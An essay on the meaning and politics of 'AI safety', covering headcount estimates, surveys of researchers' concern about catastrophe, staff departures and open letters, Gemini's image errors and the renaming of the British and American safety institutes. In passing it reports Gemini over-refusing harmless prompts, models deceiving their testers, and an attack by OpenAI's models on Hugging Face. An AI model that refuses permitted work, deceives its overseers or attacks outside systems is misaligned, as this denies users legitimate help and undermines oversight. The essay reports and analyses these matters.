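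*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by the same author, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. A full-time equivalent is one full-time job or several part-time jobs that add up to one. For companies, the technical count includes teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what they call an intuitive guess.

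Olson (2026) wrote in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The column is about "safety-oriented roles" at AI companies, and the first harms it mentions are errors and damage to users' mental health, which suggests a broader definition of safety than the LessWrong counts use. Two months later, Zico Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI alone.

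| Count | Total | Whom it covers | Content-safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* | About 400 | Known organizations and Alignment Forum authors | Mostly left out |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | About 1,100 | Full-time safety teams and governance groups | Mostly left out |
| Olson | Perhaps one planeload | Safety-oriented roles at AI companies | Probably some |
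| Kolter's testimony | About 200 | OpenAI's safety groups, including model policy and investigations | Included |

Going by the companies' own figures, adding content-safety staff at OpenAI and Google could raise the 2025 total by nearly a quarter. The analysis lists 15 technical and 10 governance staff at OpenAI. Replacing those 25 with Kolter's 200 would raise the worldwide total from about 1,100 to about 1,275, and adding the roughly 90 "AI responsibility" staff whom Google planned to move out of DeepMind would bring it to about 1,365. These numbers come from different years, and both groups include people who work on catastrophic risks, so the increase doesn't measure content safety alone. But it leaves out Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese developers and the contractors who review content.

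The existing total also follows its rule inconsistently. It counts 30 technical staff at DeepMind, about the size of the AGI Safety and Alignment team, and so seems to leave out the people who work on Gemini's behavior. Yet it includes the 15 staff it attributes to the AI Now Institute and 15 at the Ada Lovelace Institute, both of which work largely on the present-day social effects of AI, and 50 at the European AI Office, which works on AI regulation generally. A count limited to work on catastrophic risk would have to exclude some of these people.

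Even by its own criteria, the total is probably too low. In one discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and in another the author promised to add organizations the search had missed. Another commenter noticed that the new analysis had also raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that if the author kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, the current figure might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The author attributed some of the change instead to the new model's assumption that each organization has always had as many staff as it has now. The model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded.

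The growth rate for technical staff is unreliable. The model gives 21% a year, but comparing the two headline counts gives about 26%, some of which comes from listing more organizations. Neither number is a good measure of how the wider meaning of "safety" affected recruitment.

### Did refusals put engineers off?

In 2022, some people in the catastrophic-risk community argued that the shared label was driving away the engineers they needed. The content filters they had in mind were those on GPT-3 and on image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E.

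Suppose a programmer asks for a harmless picture and gets a safety warning, but the next request gets past the filter and produces something grotesque. The programmer concludes that "safety" is the company's polite word for protecting itself from lawsuits or treating its customers like children, and doesn't listen when somebody later uses the same word to talk about extinction. People who held this view worried most about open-source developers, who might have collaborated with the field and now had a reason to work against it.

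They suggested that companies admit when a filter existed for legal reasons, and keep unwanted material out of the training data instead of visibly blocking users' requests. They also wanted separate names for work on bias and work on existential risk.

Their evidence was a handful of tweets found by searching for "AI safety" and "AI ethics". The tweets show that some people were annoyed, but not how many, or whether any of them would otherwise have considered a job in the field. Skeptics replied that safety researchers and AI ethicists had been quarreling long before these filters existed, and that prominent ethicists who attacked the safety community had far larger audiences than anyone in the sample.

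After ChatGPT's release, a similar complaint appeared about staff inside AI companies. According to one plausible but second-hand account, some well-funded laboratories that trailed the leaders treated a jailbreak of a minor model as an emergency, and their employees came to see safety as unserious.

Others thought the public was hardly confused. Claude would refuse both to write an erotic story and to explain how to make a plague, and would give the same kind of reason for each, so they thought users could reasonably treat the two as one project. Those who disagreed replied that although researchers worried about extinction had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, different people did most of the detailed moderation work. That fairly describes how Google DeepMind divides the work, but users can't see the division when a model refuses a request.

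AI safety has plenty of junior applicants, which suggests that chatbot refusals did not seriously damage recruitment overall. Many research fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and such programs expect to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as the 2025 analysis counted in the whole field. Employers report a shortage of experienced researchers who can work alone and supervise others. Some senior engineers may have stayed away because they associated safety with being lectured by chatbots, but the field had only about 400 people in 2022, so it would have been short of experienced researchers anyway.

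### People the broad label may have brought in

The opposing argument is that the broad label attracted money, jobs and people that a narrower one would have lost. The clearest example is Yarin Gal's preference for the shorter job title, as David Krueger recalled it, though it concerns only one person. Even a critic of the shared label thought "notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for work on preventing human extinction, was too ridiculous to spread.

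Some of the best evidence that the broad label helped comes from people who disliked it. One critic accused safety staff at OpenAI of blurring the line between protecting the company's brand and preventing extinction to gain influence inside the company. The same critic accused outside groups of listing bias and discrimination alongside AI takeover to win political allies. These accusations are one person's account of other people's motives, but if they are true, the broad label worked, at least for a while.

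A more innocent explanation is that nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. Researchers therefore test a small model on a present-day problem and mention the long-term danger to explain why the problem matters. Academics are used to this kind of motivation and discount it. At AI companies, where researchers have unusual influence, it can produce a "long-term safety" team that spends most of its time on short-term problems. Such a team could employ people who cared about either kind of safety, without anyone intending to mislead them.

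The timing of the field's growth doesn't clearly suggest that the label drove recruitment. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, technical staff numbers begin to rise quickly around 2020, two years before ChatGPT made refusals widely known. Non-technical work speeds up around 2023, which fits the label explanation better, but by then ChatGPT had alarmed many people and governments had started to hire. OpenAI's safety staff also grew after 2023, but a company with that many users would have needed moderators whatever it called them.

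Data from training programs doesn't settle the question either. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. That figure is some evidence of how well the program places its graduates, but it doesn't show whether they would have applied to a program with "existential risk" in its name.

There is even less evidence about trust and safety workers. OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised for people with experience of abuse, fraud and content enforcement, but no published figures show how many left social media companies for AI companies, or whether the word "safety" influenced them. Some may have moved for the high pay or because of layoffs elsewhere. An employer could test the effect of the label by advertising the same vacancy as "AI safety" and as "trust and safety" and comparing who applied.

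## Whether safety staff come to share concern about catastrophe

An engineer who joins OpenAI to catch fraudsters works in the same part of the company as people who test whether its models could help someone make a nerve agent. At Anthropic, one department does both jobs. Colleagues this close might change each other's minds about how dangerous AI is, but it isn't obvious which group would persuade the other.

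The *contact hypothesis* is that safety staff pick up concern about catastrophe from the colleagues and research around them. A moderation engineer reads internal reports of models deceiving their testers, has lunch with people who expect worse, and after a year or two expects it too. The *product hypothesis* is that staff come to understand "safety" through their daily work. A moderation engineer who spends the week on launch dates and user complaints never forms a view about extinction, and an alignment researcher who moves to product work slowly loses theirs.

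Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, has described something like the second process. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the views a company treats as reasonable depend on what most people there think and on their incentives. His example was the belief that humanity would benefit if one's own company won the race to general AI.

If contact with alignment researchers matters, moderation staff should grow more worried about catastrophe the longer they stay, and those who work beside the researchers should change more than those in a distant division. If product work matters more, moderation staff should stay about as worried as when they arrived, and researchers who move onto products should become less worried even if they stay at the company. Both effects could occur, in different people. It is also possible that hardly anyone changes,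 and that companies differ in outlook because they hired different people.

### How people enter the community

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, is the closest thing to fieldwork on how this concern spreads. Ahmed studies technology and society at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast, she said the group began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. They wanted to know how ideas once confined to a small, close circle were reaching outsiders.

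They argue that people worried about existential risk form an "epistemic community", a group with common values and a common way of producing knowledge. They examined four parts of the community's work, which support one another: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A forecast that dangerous AI is close makes a career in safety seem urgent, a career adviser points to a fellowship, and the fellow's research goes back onto the forum. Members then take jobs across industry, universities and government. According to the abstract on Princeton CITP's website, this ensures that they keep a say in the global debate.

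Most of this contact happens before anyone is hired, so it may support the contact hypothesis less than it seems to. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, in a campus group. The student decides to work on AI risk and only then joins a technology company, already concerned. The researchers deliberately left out neighboring communities, so the study offers little evidence about a former Facebook moderator working alongside such a newcomer. It also has no record of what anyone believed before they encountered the community.

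Ahmed's interviews also suggest that people can join in without being persuaded. On the philosophy podcast *Overthink* (*Episode 101*), Ahmed described most interviewees as earnest, but not all of them considered themselves effective altruists or accepted longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Since 2019, Ahmed had met people who wore effective altruism merchandise but said they just liked the company. Some computer science professors took the community's funding to get out of a semester's teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the grants. A moderation engineer could likewise pick up the vocabulary, go to the talks and still think extinction is far-fetched.

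Ahmed suspects that people can also apply the vocabulary to quite ordinary product work, such as watermarking, which marks a chatbot's text so that others can tell a machine wrote it. Ahmed thinks watermarking is a useful, limited fix and wonders why it needs a story about heroes saving the future. Staff who learn to tell such a story might sound as if they had come to share the concern about catastrophe, even though neither their work nor their fears had changed.

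Ahmed is a critic of the community and regards much of its alarm as speculation, which may color Ahmed's account of its motives. But Ahmed observes that when ChatGPT came out, skeptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became very concerned after seeing what it could do. This counts against crediting or blaming the workplace for such concern, since anyone with an internet connection could see the same thing.

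### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

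Many respondents didn't know the field's basic terms. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The figures for the alignment problem were 33% and 47%.

People who knew these terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. If that is right, a moderation engineer who learned about the research from colleagues would probably become more concerned.

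The correlations are weak, though. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. People are also most likely to have met the more obscure terms on the community's own forums, so a vocabulary test partly measures membership in that community.

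Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short, randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. The four passages were a piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid account by Leopold Aschenbrenner of how soon general AI might arrive, and, for comparison, a magazine article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. Reading for a few minutes is also very different from spending two years in an office, so the result is only weak evidence against the contact hypothesis.

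Before the reading, the occupations differed in their average answers to Field's questions, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
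| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The industry respondents were the most likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, even compared with the safety researchers. So an engineer can fully support "safety" and still think the talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. This is roughly the attitude the product hypothesis predicts in a moderation team.

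These numbers are weak evidence. The safety averages probably come from seven people and the industry averages from fourteen, since every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh and every average in the industry column is a multiple of one-fourteenth. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Field also did not separate safety researchers who work on content from those who work on catastrophe.

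Even people who agree that catastrophic risks deserve concern may think those risks are exaggerated. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they meant that the risks are real but smaller than people generally claim.

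### What staff say and sign

Survey results vary widely with the question asked. Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% chose existential risk, which did not make the top ten, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Fortune (2026), the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. These results are compatible, since a person can take a 5% chance of extinction seriously and still worry more about fake news because it is already happening.

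Both surveys covered AI researchers in general. No published survey seems to have asked content-safety staff at AI companies about extinction, so the best available evidence on company employees is what they have been willing to sign or post.

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it, and Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324 signers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

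The list shows that concern about the pace of AI extends beyond alignment teams. A trust and safety analyst at OpenAI signed, as did a trust and safety engineer at Meta and several people in product or data jobs on OpenAI's safety teams. But recruiters, salespeople and someone who makes robots signed too. Nobody can tell whether moderation staff were more likely to sign than salespeople, because most signers gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff", and 267 gave no name.

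Signing the statement also didn't require anyone to believe in a catastrophe. One OpenAI researcher wrote in a public comment that the race had to slow down for humanity to survive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said more drily that the statement would help establish that people in the industry saw a possible need for coordination. An Anthropic employee wrote about liberty and prosperity.

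Some Anthropic staff have gone further than the statement. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk at more than 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, a third researcher, says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

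If Marks is right, the contact hypothesis would predict this, since senior people have usually been around longest. But one would also expect it at a company whose founders left OpenAI already worried about AI and hired people who agreed with them. Anthropic might also promote people who share its founders' outlook, and senior staff may know more about unreleased models. Marks was giving a general impression of colleagues and offered no figures. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks also don't say whether the people who run Anthropic's fraud filters feel the same way.

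Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as quoted by TechSpot, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt locked in a race. The signatures also suggest more concern at Anthropic, which supplied nearly three times as many names as Google despite being far smaller. OpenAI serves a vast number of consumers, so the product hypothesis could explain its difference from Anthropic, but hiring could too.

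Staff may express less concern in public than they feel, or more. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and admit to fear in private. Qureshi describes the journalist Jasmine Sun's off-the-record interviews with AI researchers, some of whom also thought their technology might kill everyone. Critics reply that such warnings make the companies look powerful and raise their value. To get honest answers, a survey would have to be anonymous and run by someone outside the companies.

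### Who left OpenAI

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of general AI at OpenAI were still there. He had already left and was relying on what he knew of former colleagues, so the numbers are rough. They don't include staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current products.

The product hypothesis seems to explain this well. OpenAI was turning toward products, and Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" and a chilling effect on those who tried to publish research on risk. But leaving OpenAI didn't necessarily mean giving up on the problem. Goldman names ten of the people who left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of Superalignment. Six of the ten signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later from other companies: Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov from Anthropic, Schulman from Thinking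 Machines, and Sutskever from Safe Superintelligence. At least these six probably remained concerned after they left.

We can learn less from the departures about the 16 who stayed. Some moved to other teams where they could do similar research, and Kokotajlo still had friends working on the subject at the company. Others may have changed their minds, thought they could do more good inside, or liked the pay. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons, even among those who had left.

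In June 2024, thirteen people signed an open letter, sometimes cited in this argument, that asked AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks without fear of retaliation. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes all thirteen as former OpenAI employees, but some still worked at OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind. The letter listed the signers' employers but not their teams, and six signed anonymously. Of the named signers, Kokotajlo had worked on governance and William Saunders on Superalignment, and none was known for content moderation. This suggests that in 2024 the people willing to take a public risk over AI safety came mainly from the catastrophic-risk side, although the anonymous signers' jobs are unknown.

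Departures are even harder to interpret when "safety" covers so many kinds of work. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* groups several exits from the summer of 2026 under OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. They include three people with quite different jobs: the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar; the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke; and Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment and later became chief futurist. In the same weeks, the company lost its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, and a source told Axios that strategy was behind the wider changes.

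### Careers across the divide

A few people have worked on both kinds of safety, and their careers are public even if their beliefs are not.

Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, is the clearest case of someone who stayed in content policy and didn't switch to alignment research. He had good professional reasons to stay after fifteen years in the field, so his choice doesn't show that he thought catastrophe unlikely.

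Heidecke, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, was responsible for moderation and, by the end of 2025, also for the team that assessed catastrophic risks. A manager in that position has to learn about both, and few jobs would give someone more contact with both. But holding the job doesn't show whether the manager's view of extinction risk changed as a result.

Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's model policy team, which worked on how ChatGPT should answer people in emotional distress. Vallone later joined Anthropic's alignment team and signed "Pacing the Frontier" while there. Of all the public careers, this one looks most like the path the contact hypothesis describes, from users' well-being today to the control of advanced AI. But "alignment" at an AI company can also mean shaping how a chatbot treats its users, so the subject of Vallone's work may not have changed much. There is also no signature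 from before the move to compare with this one.

Dave Orr moved in the opposite direction, from DeepMind's AGI safety team to Anthropic's Safeguards department. If the product hypothesis is right, Orr's concern should have faded in the new job. Orr still expressed worry openly in a recruiting post, but wrote it soon after arriving and for a forum full of people worried about extinction, so the post is a weak test of the hypothesis.

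Researchers can evidently work on a problem without identifying with the people who worry about it most, and even colleagues may not accept the same label. David Krueger tells a story about Yarin Gal, who accepted "AI safety" but not "AI existential safety". Gal may have thought the risk small, disliked the phrase, or wanted an accurate name for research that was mostly about other things. Krueger has also described a researcher who was happy to do "alignment" but wanted nothing to do with "that crazy safety stuff".

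### Measuring the same people twice

None of this evidence shows that anyone came to share the concern about catastrophe, or that anyone's concern faded, because nobody measured what these people believed before they took the job. Differences in who is hired and who quits can produce the same patterns that the two hypotheses predict.

Suppose a safety department has 100 employees, 30 of whom think extinction is a serious risk, and no one who works there ever changes their mind. If 14 of the 30 leave, 16 of the remaining 86 employees are worried, so the share falls from 30% to about 19%. A survey at this point would suggest that product work had reduced people's concern. If the company then hires 20 engineers from research fellowships, all of them already worried, the share rises to 36 out of 106, or about 34%, and the next survey would suggest that concern was spreading.

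A panel study, which puts the same questions to the same people several times, would avoid this problem. Researchers would recruit people who had accepted jobs at several AI companies and question them before their first day, then every six months for two or three years. The panel would need moderation engineers, alignment researchers, and engineers hired for work unrelated to safety, such as billing. The researchers would have to keep following people who quit, since they may be the ones whose views changed most.

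*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers a small model for the questionnaire. Before an event at Harvard, attendees estimated the probability of an AI existential catastrophe by choosing one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also rated their agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards they answered the same questions again, along with a new one about how much they had already heard of the arguments. A panel study should ask that question at the start, before new colleagues can affect the answer. The Harvard study covers a single event, so it can't show whether a change of opinion would last through a year of product deadlines.

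A workplace panel would also need to ask how often staff work with alignment researchers, because the contact hypothesis is about contact rather than the name of the department. It would need to find out what staff count as AI safety, too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the definition researchers would endorse differs from the one that guides what they say and do. It would therefore be better to have staff divide an imaginary budget between projects, such as a hate-speech filter and a test for deceptive models, than to ask them for a definition.

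The billing engineers serve as a comparison group because the news affects everyone. Suppose 20% of new moderation engineers strongly agree with the extinction statement when hired, and 40% do two years later. If billing engineers went from 20% to 32% over the same two years, then 12 points of the moderation engineers' 20-point increase probably came from events that everyone heard about, such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. The job itself would explain at most the other eight points. Even those could reflect the kind of person who chooses moderation work, unless the company assigned some new hires to teams at random.

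Such a study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% in a simple comparison. Each group would be larger than OpenAI's whole safety staff, by Zico Kolter's count. Surveying the same people repeatedly would reduce the number needed, but one company would probably still have too few. The companies would also have to let outsiders ask their staff whether the product might kill everyone, and their lawyers might advise against that.

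Reorganizations offer an easier test. Google's plan to move its responsibility staff from DeepMind to global affairs would separate them from researchers they had worked beside. Because the staff didn't choose the move, self-selection is much less of a problem. A short anonymous survey of them and of colleagues who stayed at DeepMind, taken before the move and again a year later, could have shown whether concern about catastrophe fades when people stop working near those researchers, but there is no sign that anyone ran the first survey.

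## When "safety" was read as censorship

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and seemed to refuse to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). The pictures spread quickly online, and on February 22 Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. Sixteen months later, the US commerce secretary complained of "censorship" when he announced that a government institute would drop the word "safety" from its name.

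### What went wrong with Gemini

Google published its explanation the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the three-week-old feature to avoid the known failings of image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people. Because Google has users all over the world, it also wanted someone who asked for football players to get people of more than one ethnicity.

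The tuning did not make exceptions for requests where a mixed group was clearly wrong, including many historical ones. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts, which researchers call over-refusal. Raghavan, a senior vice president, denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

By the definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, this was an accident, but critics saw it as a policy. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024), and *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) listed him among those calling the company "woke". Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* said the images often downplayed or ignored white people.

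These early complaints were about race and honesty, and Raghavan didn't describe the tuning as safety work either. But Google had previously counted such work as safety, since LaMDA's safety rules covered stereotypes.

In June 2024, Axios cited an all-Black portrait of America's founding fathers as an example of what happens when a company turns its guardrails up too high. It reported that people on the right took such results as proof that they could not trust the big companies' AI. Musk was leading an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing guardrails against offensive speech, a meaning someone could sincerely hold if they thought censorship was more dangerous than hate speech. In May, he had told the Milken Institute that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth was politically incorrect.

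### Musk's company

Musk had used "AI safety" in its older sense for years. In August 2017 he wrote on Twitter that anyone not concerned about AI safety should be, because AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". Fortune (2023) mentioned the message when he launched his AI company, xAI. According to xAI's website, the director of the Center for AI Safety would advise the company.

xAI's record on free speech was mixed. In February 2025 its chatbot, Grok, blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, 2025). That July, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety reports, although Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025).

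In February 2026, after half of xAI's founders had left, The Verge spoke to former employees for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* One called safety "a dead org" at the company. Another said that neither the image model nor the chatbot had any safety. The same person said Musk wanted fewer restraints on Grok because "safety means censorship, in a sense, to him", as quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*.

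Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. This explanation doesn't address what the people who left said about safety.

The remark about censorship is one anonymous person's hedged view of Musk's motives, though it fits what Musk had said in public. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a presentation he was due to give its leaders on the subject (Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)).

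The harm that followed was mostly the kind that trust and safety teams handle. People used Grok to make sexual images of women without their consent, and even of children, and the images spread on X, Musk's social network.

Catastrophic-risk safety probably suffered at xAI too. Norman Mu, who led a safety team there and left around the same time, listed the company's first risk management framework and first rounds of safety training among the team's work. When one team does both kinds of work, an owner who dislikes content filters can easily weaken both. It is hard to tell from outside how far this happened, partly because xAI published so little about its testing.

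### Britain chooses "security"

When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose work would include looking for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

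Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, dropping bias as a topic changed its work little, and the new name mainly described what its scientists were already doing.

Outside experts were more worried. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the change might leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

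Ten days later Kyle answered part of this in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He said his own department would handle bias, through its work on checking AI systems before people rely on them and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Kyle (2025) also cited the *International AI Safety Report* to make a point the announcement had left out, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the government must not ignore these risks. Kyle had just removed "safety" from the institute's name, but he kept the catastrophic-risk community's central worry on its agenda.

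### America complains of censorship

Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried that same month that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they had social media moderation. He told Axios that safety also included keeping nuclear secrets out of models (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*).

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained of years of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

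This was an odd charge to make against that institute. Its parent agency had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That access allowed testing but gave no power over what a chatbot could say. Lutnick kept the testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for back doors in the rivals' systems, and argue against burdensome foreign regulation.

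| Kind of work | British institute after February 2025 | American center after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | Dropped; parent department handles bias | Not on the list of tasks |
| Fraud and child abuse images | New criminal misuse team | Not on the list of tasks |
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Models that act against people's wishes | Kept, according to Kyle's letter | Only hidden malicious behavior in rivals' systems |

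Observers disagreed about how much had changed in the United States. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, described the center as having the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and international competition. The task list supports MacKenzie on weapons and Carvao on loss of control. The word "demonstrable" favors dangers that testers can already measure, and in mid-2025 that strongly favored a model's ability to help with a cyberattack over its inclination to disobey.

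### The order on "woke AI"

Seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, Trump signed an executive order about chatbots' politics, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). One of its examples is a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order does not name Google, but the model is plainly Gemini. In another example, a model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

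The order's reach is modest. It applies to what federal agencies buy, and Trump declared himself hesitant to regulate models sold to everyone else. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy first, and admits uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: its developers do not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

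A company can satisfy the second principle by being open about such judgments, for instance by disclosing the model's standing instructions. If an agency cancels a contract because the company broke the rules and failed to fix the problem, the company pays to remove the system. The order also lets officials make exceptions for national security systems.

Trump's order does not contain the word "safety". In it, he objected to diversity policies, which he called "an existential threat to reliable AI", but not to models refusing to help with weapons or crime. The order is therefore good evidence that content rules had become a political liability by 2025, but it does little to show that work on catastrophic risk had become one too.

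### "Security", then "Super Intelligence"

In 2026 Washington took up catastrophic risk again, mostly under the name of security. On May 5 the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, according to EY. On June 2 Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government 30 days with their most advanced models before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, get them. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. Agencies were to decide which models qualified by running classified tests of their cyber abilities. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributed the order to growing fears of "catastrophic AI-enabled cyber risks".

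The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. This definition of security is close to the one security specialists gave Axios in 2025. But it doesn't fit Kyle's institute, which was mainly meant to protect the public from people who use AI. It also doesn't quite fit the American order, because testing how well a model can attack a network is about harm the model could do to others. The term "AI security" had acquired some of the vagueness that governments were trying to avoid.

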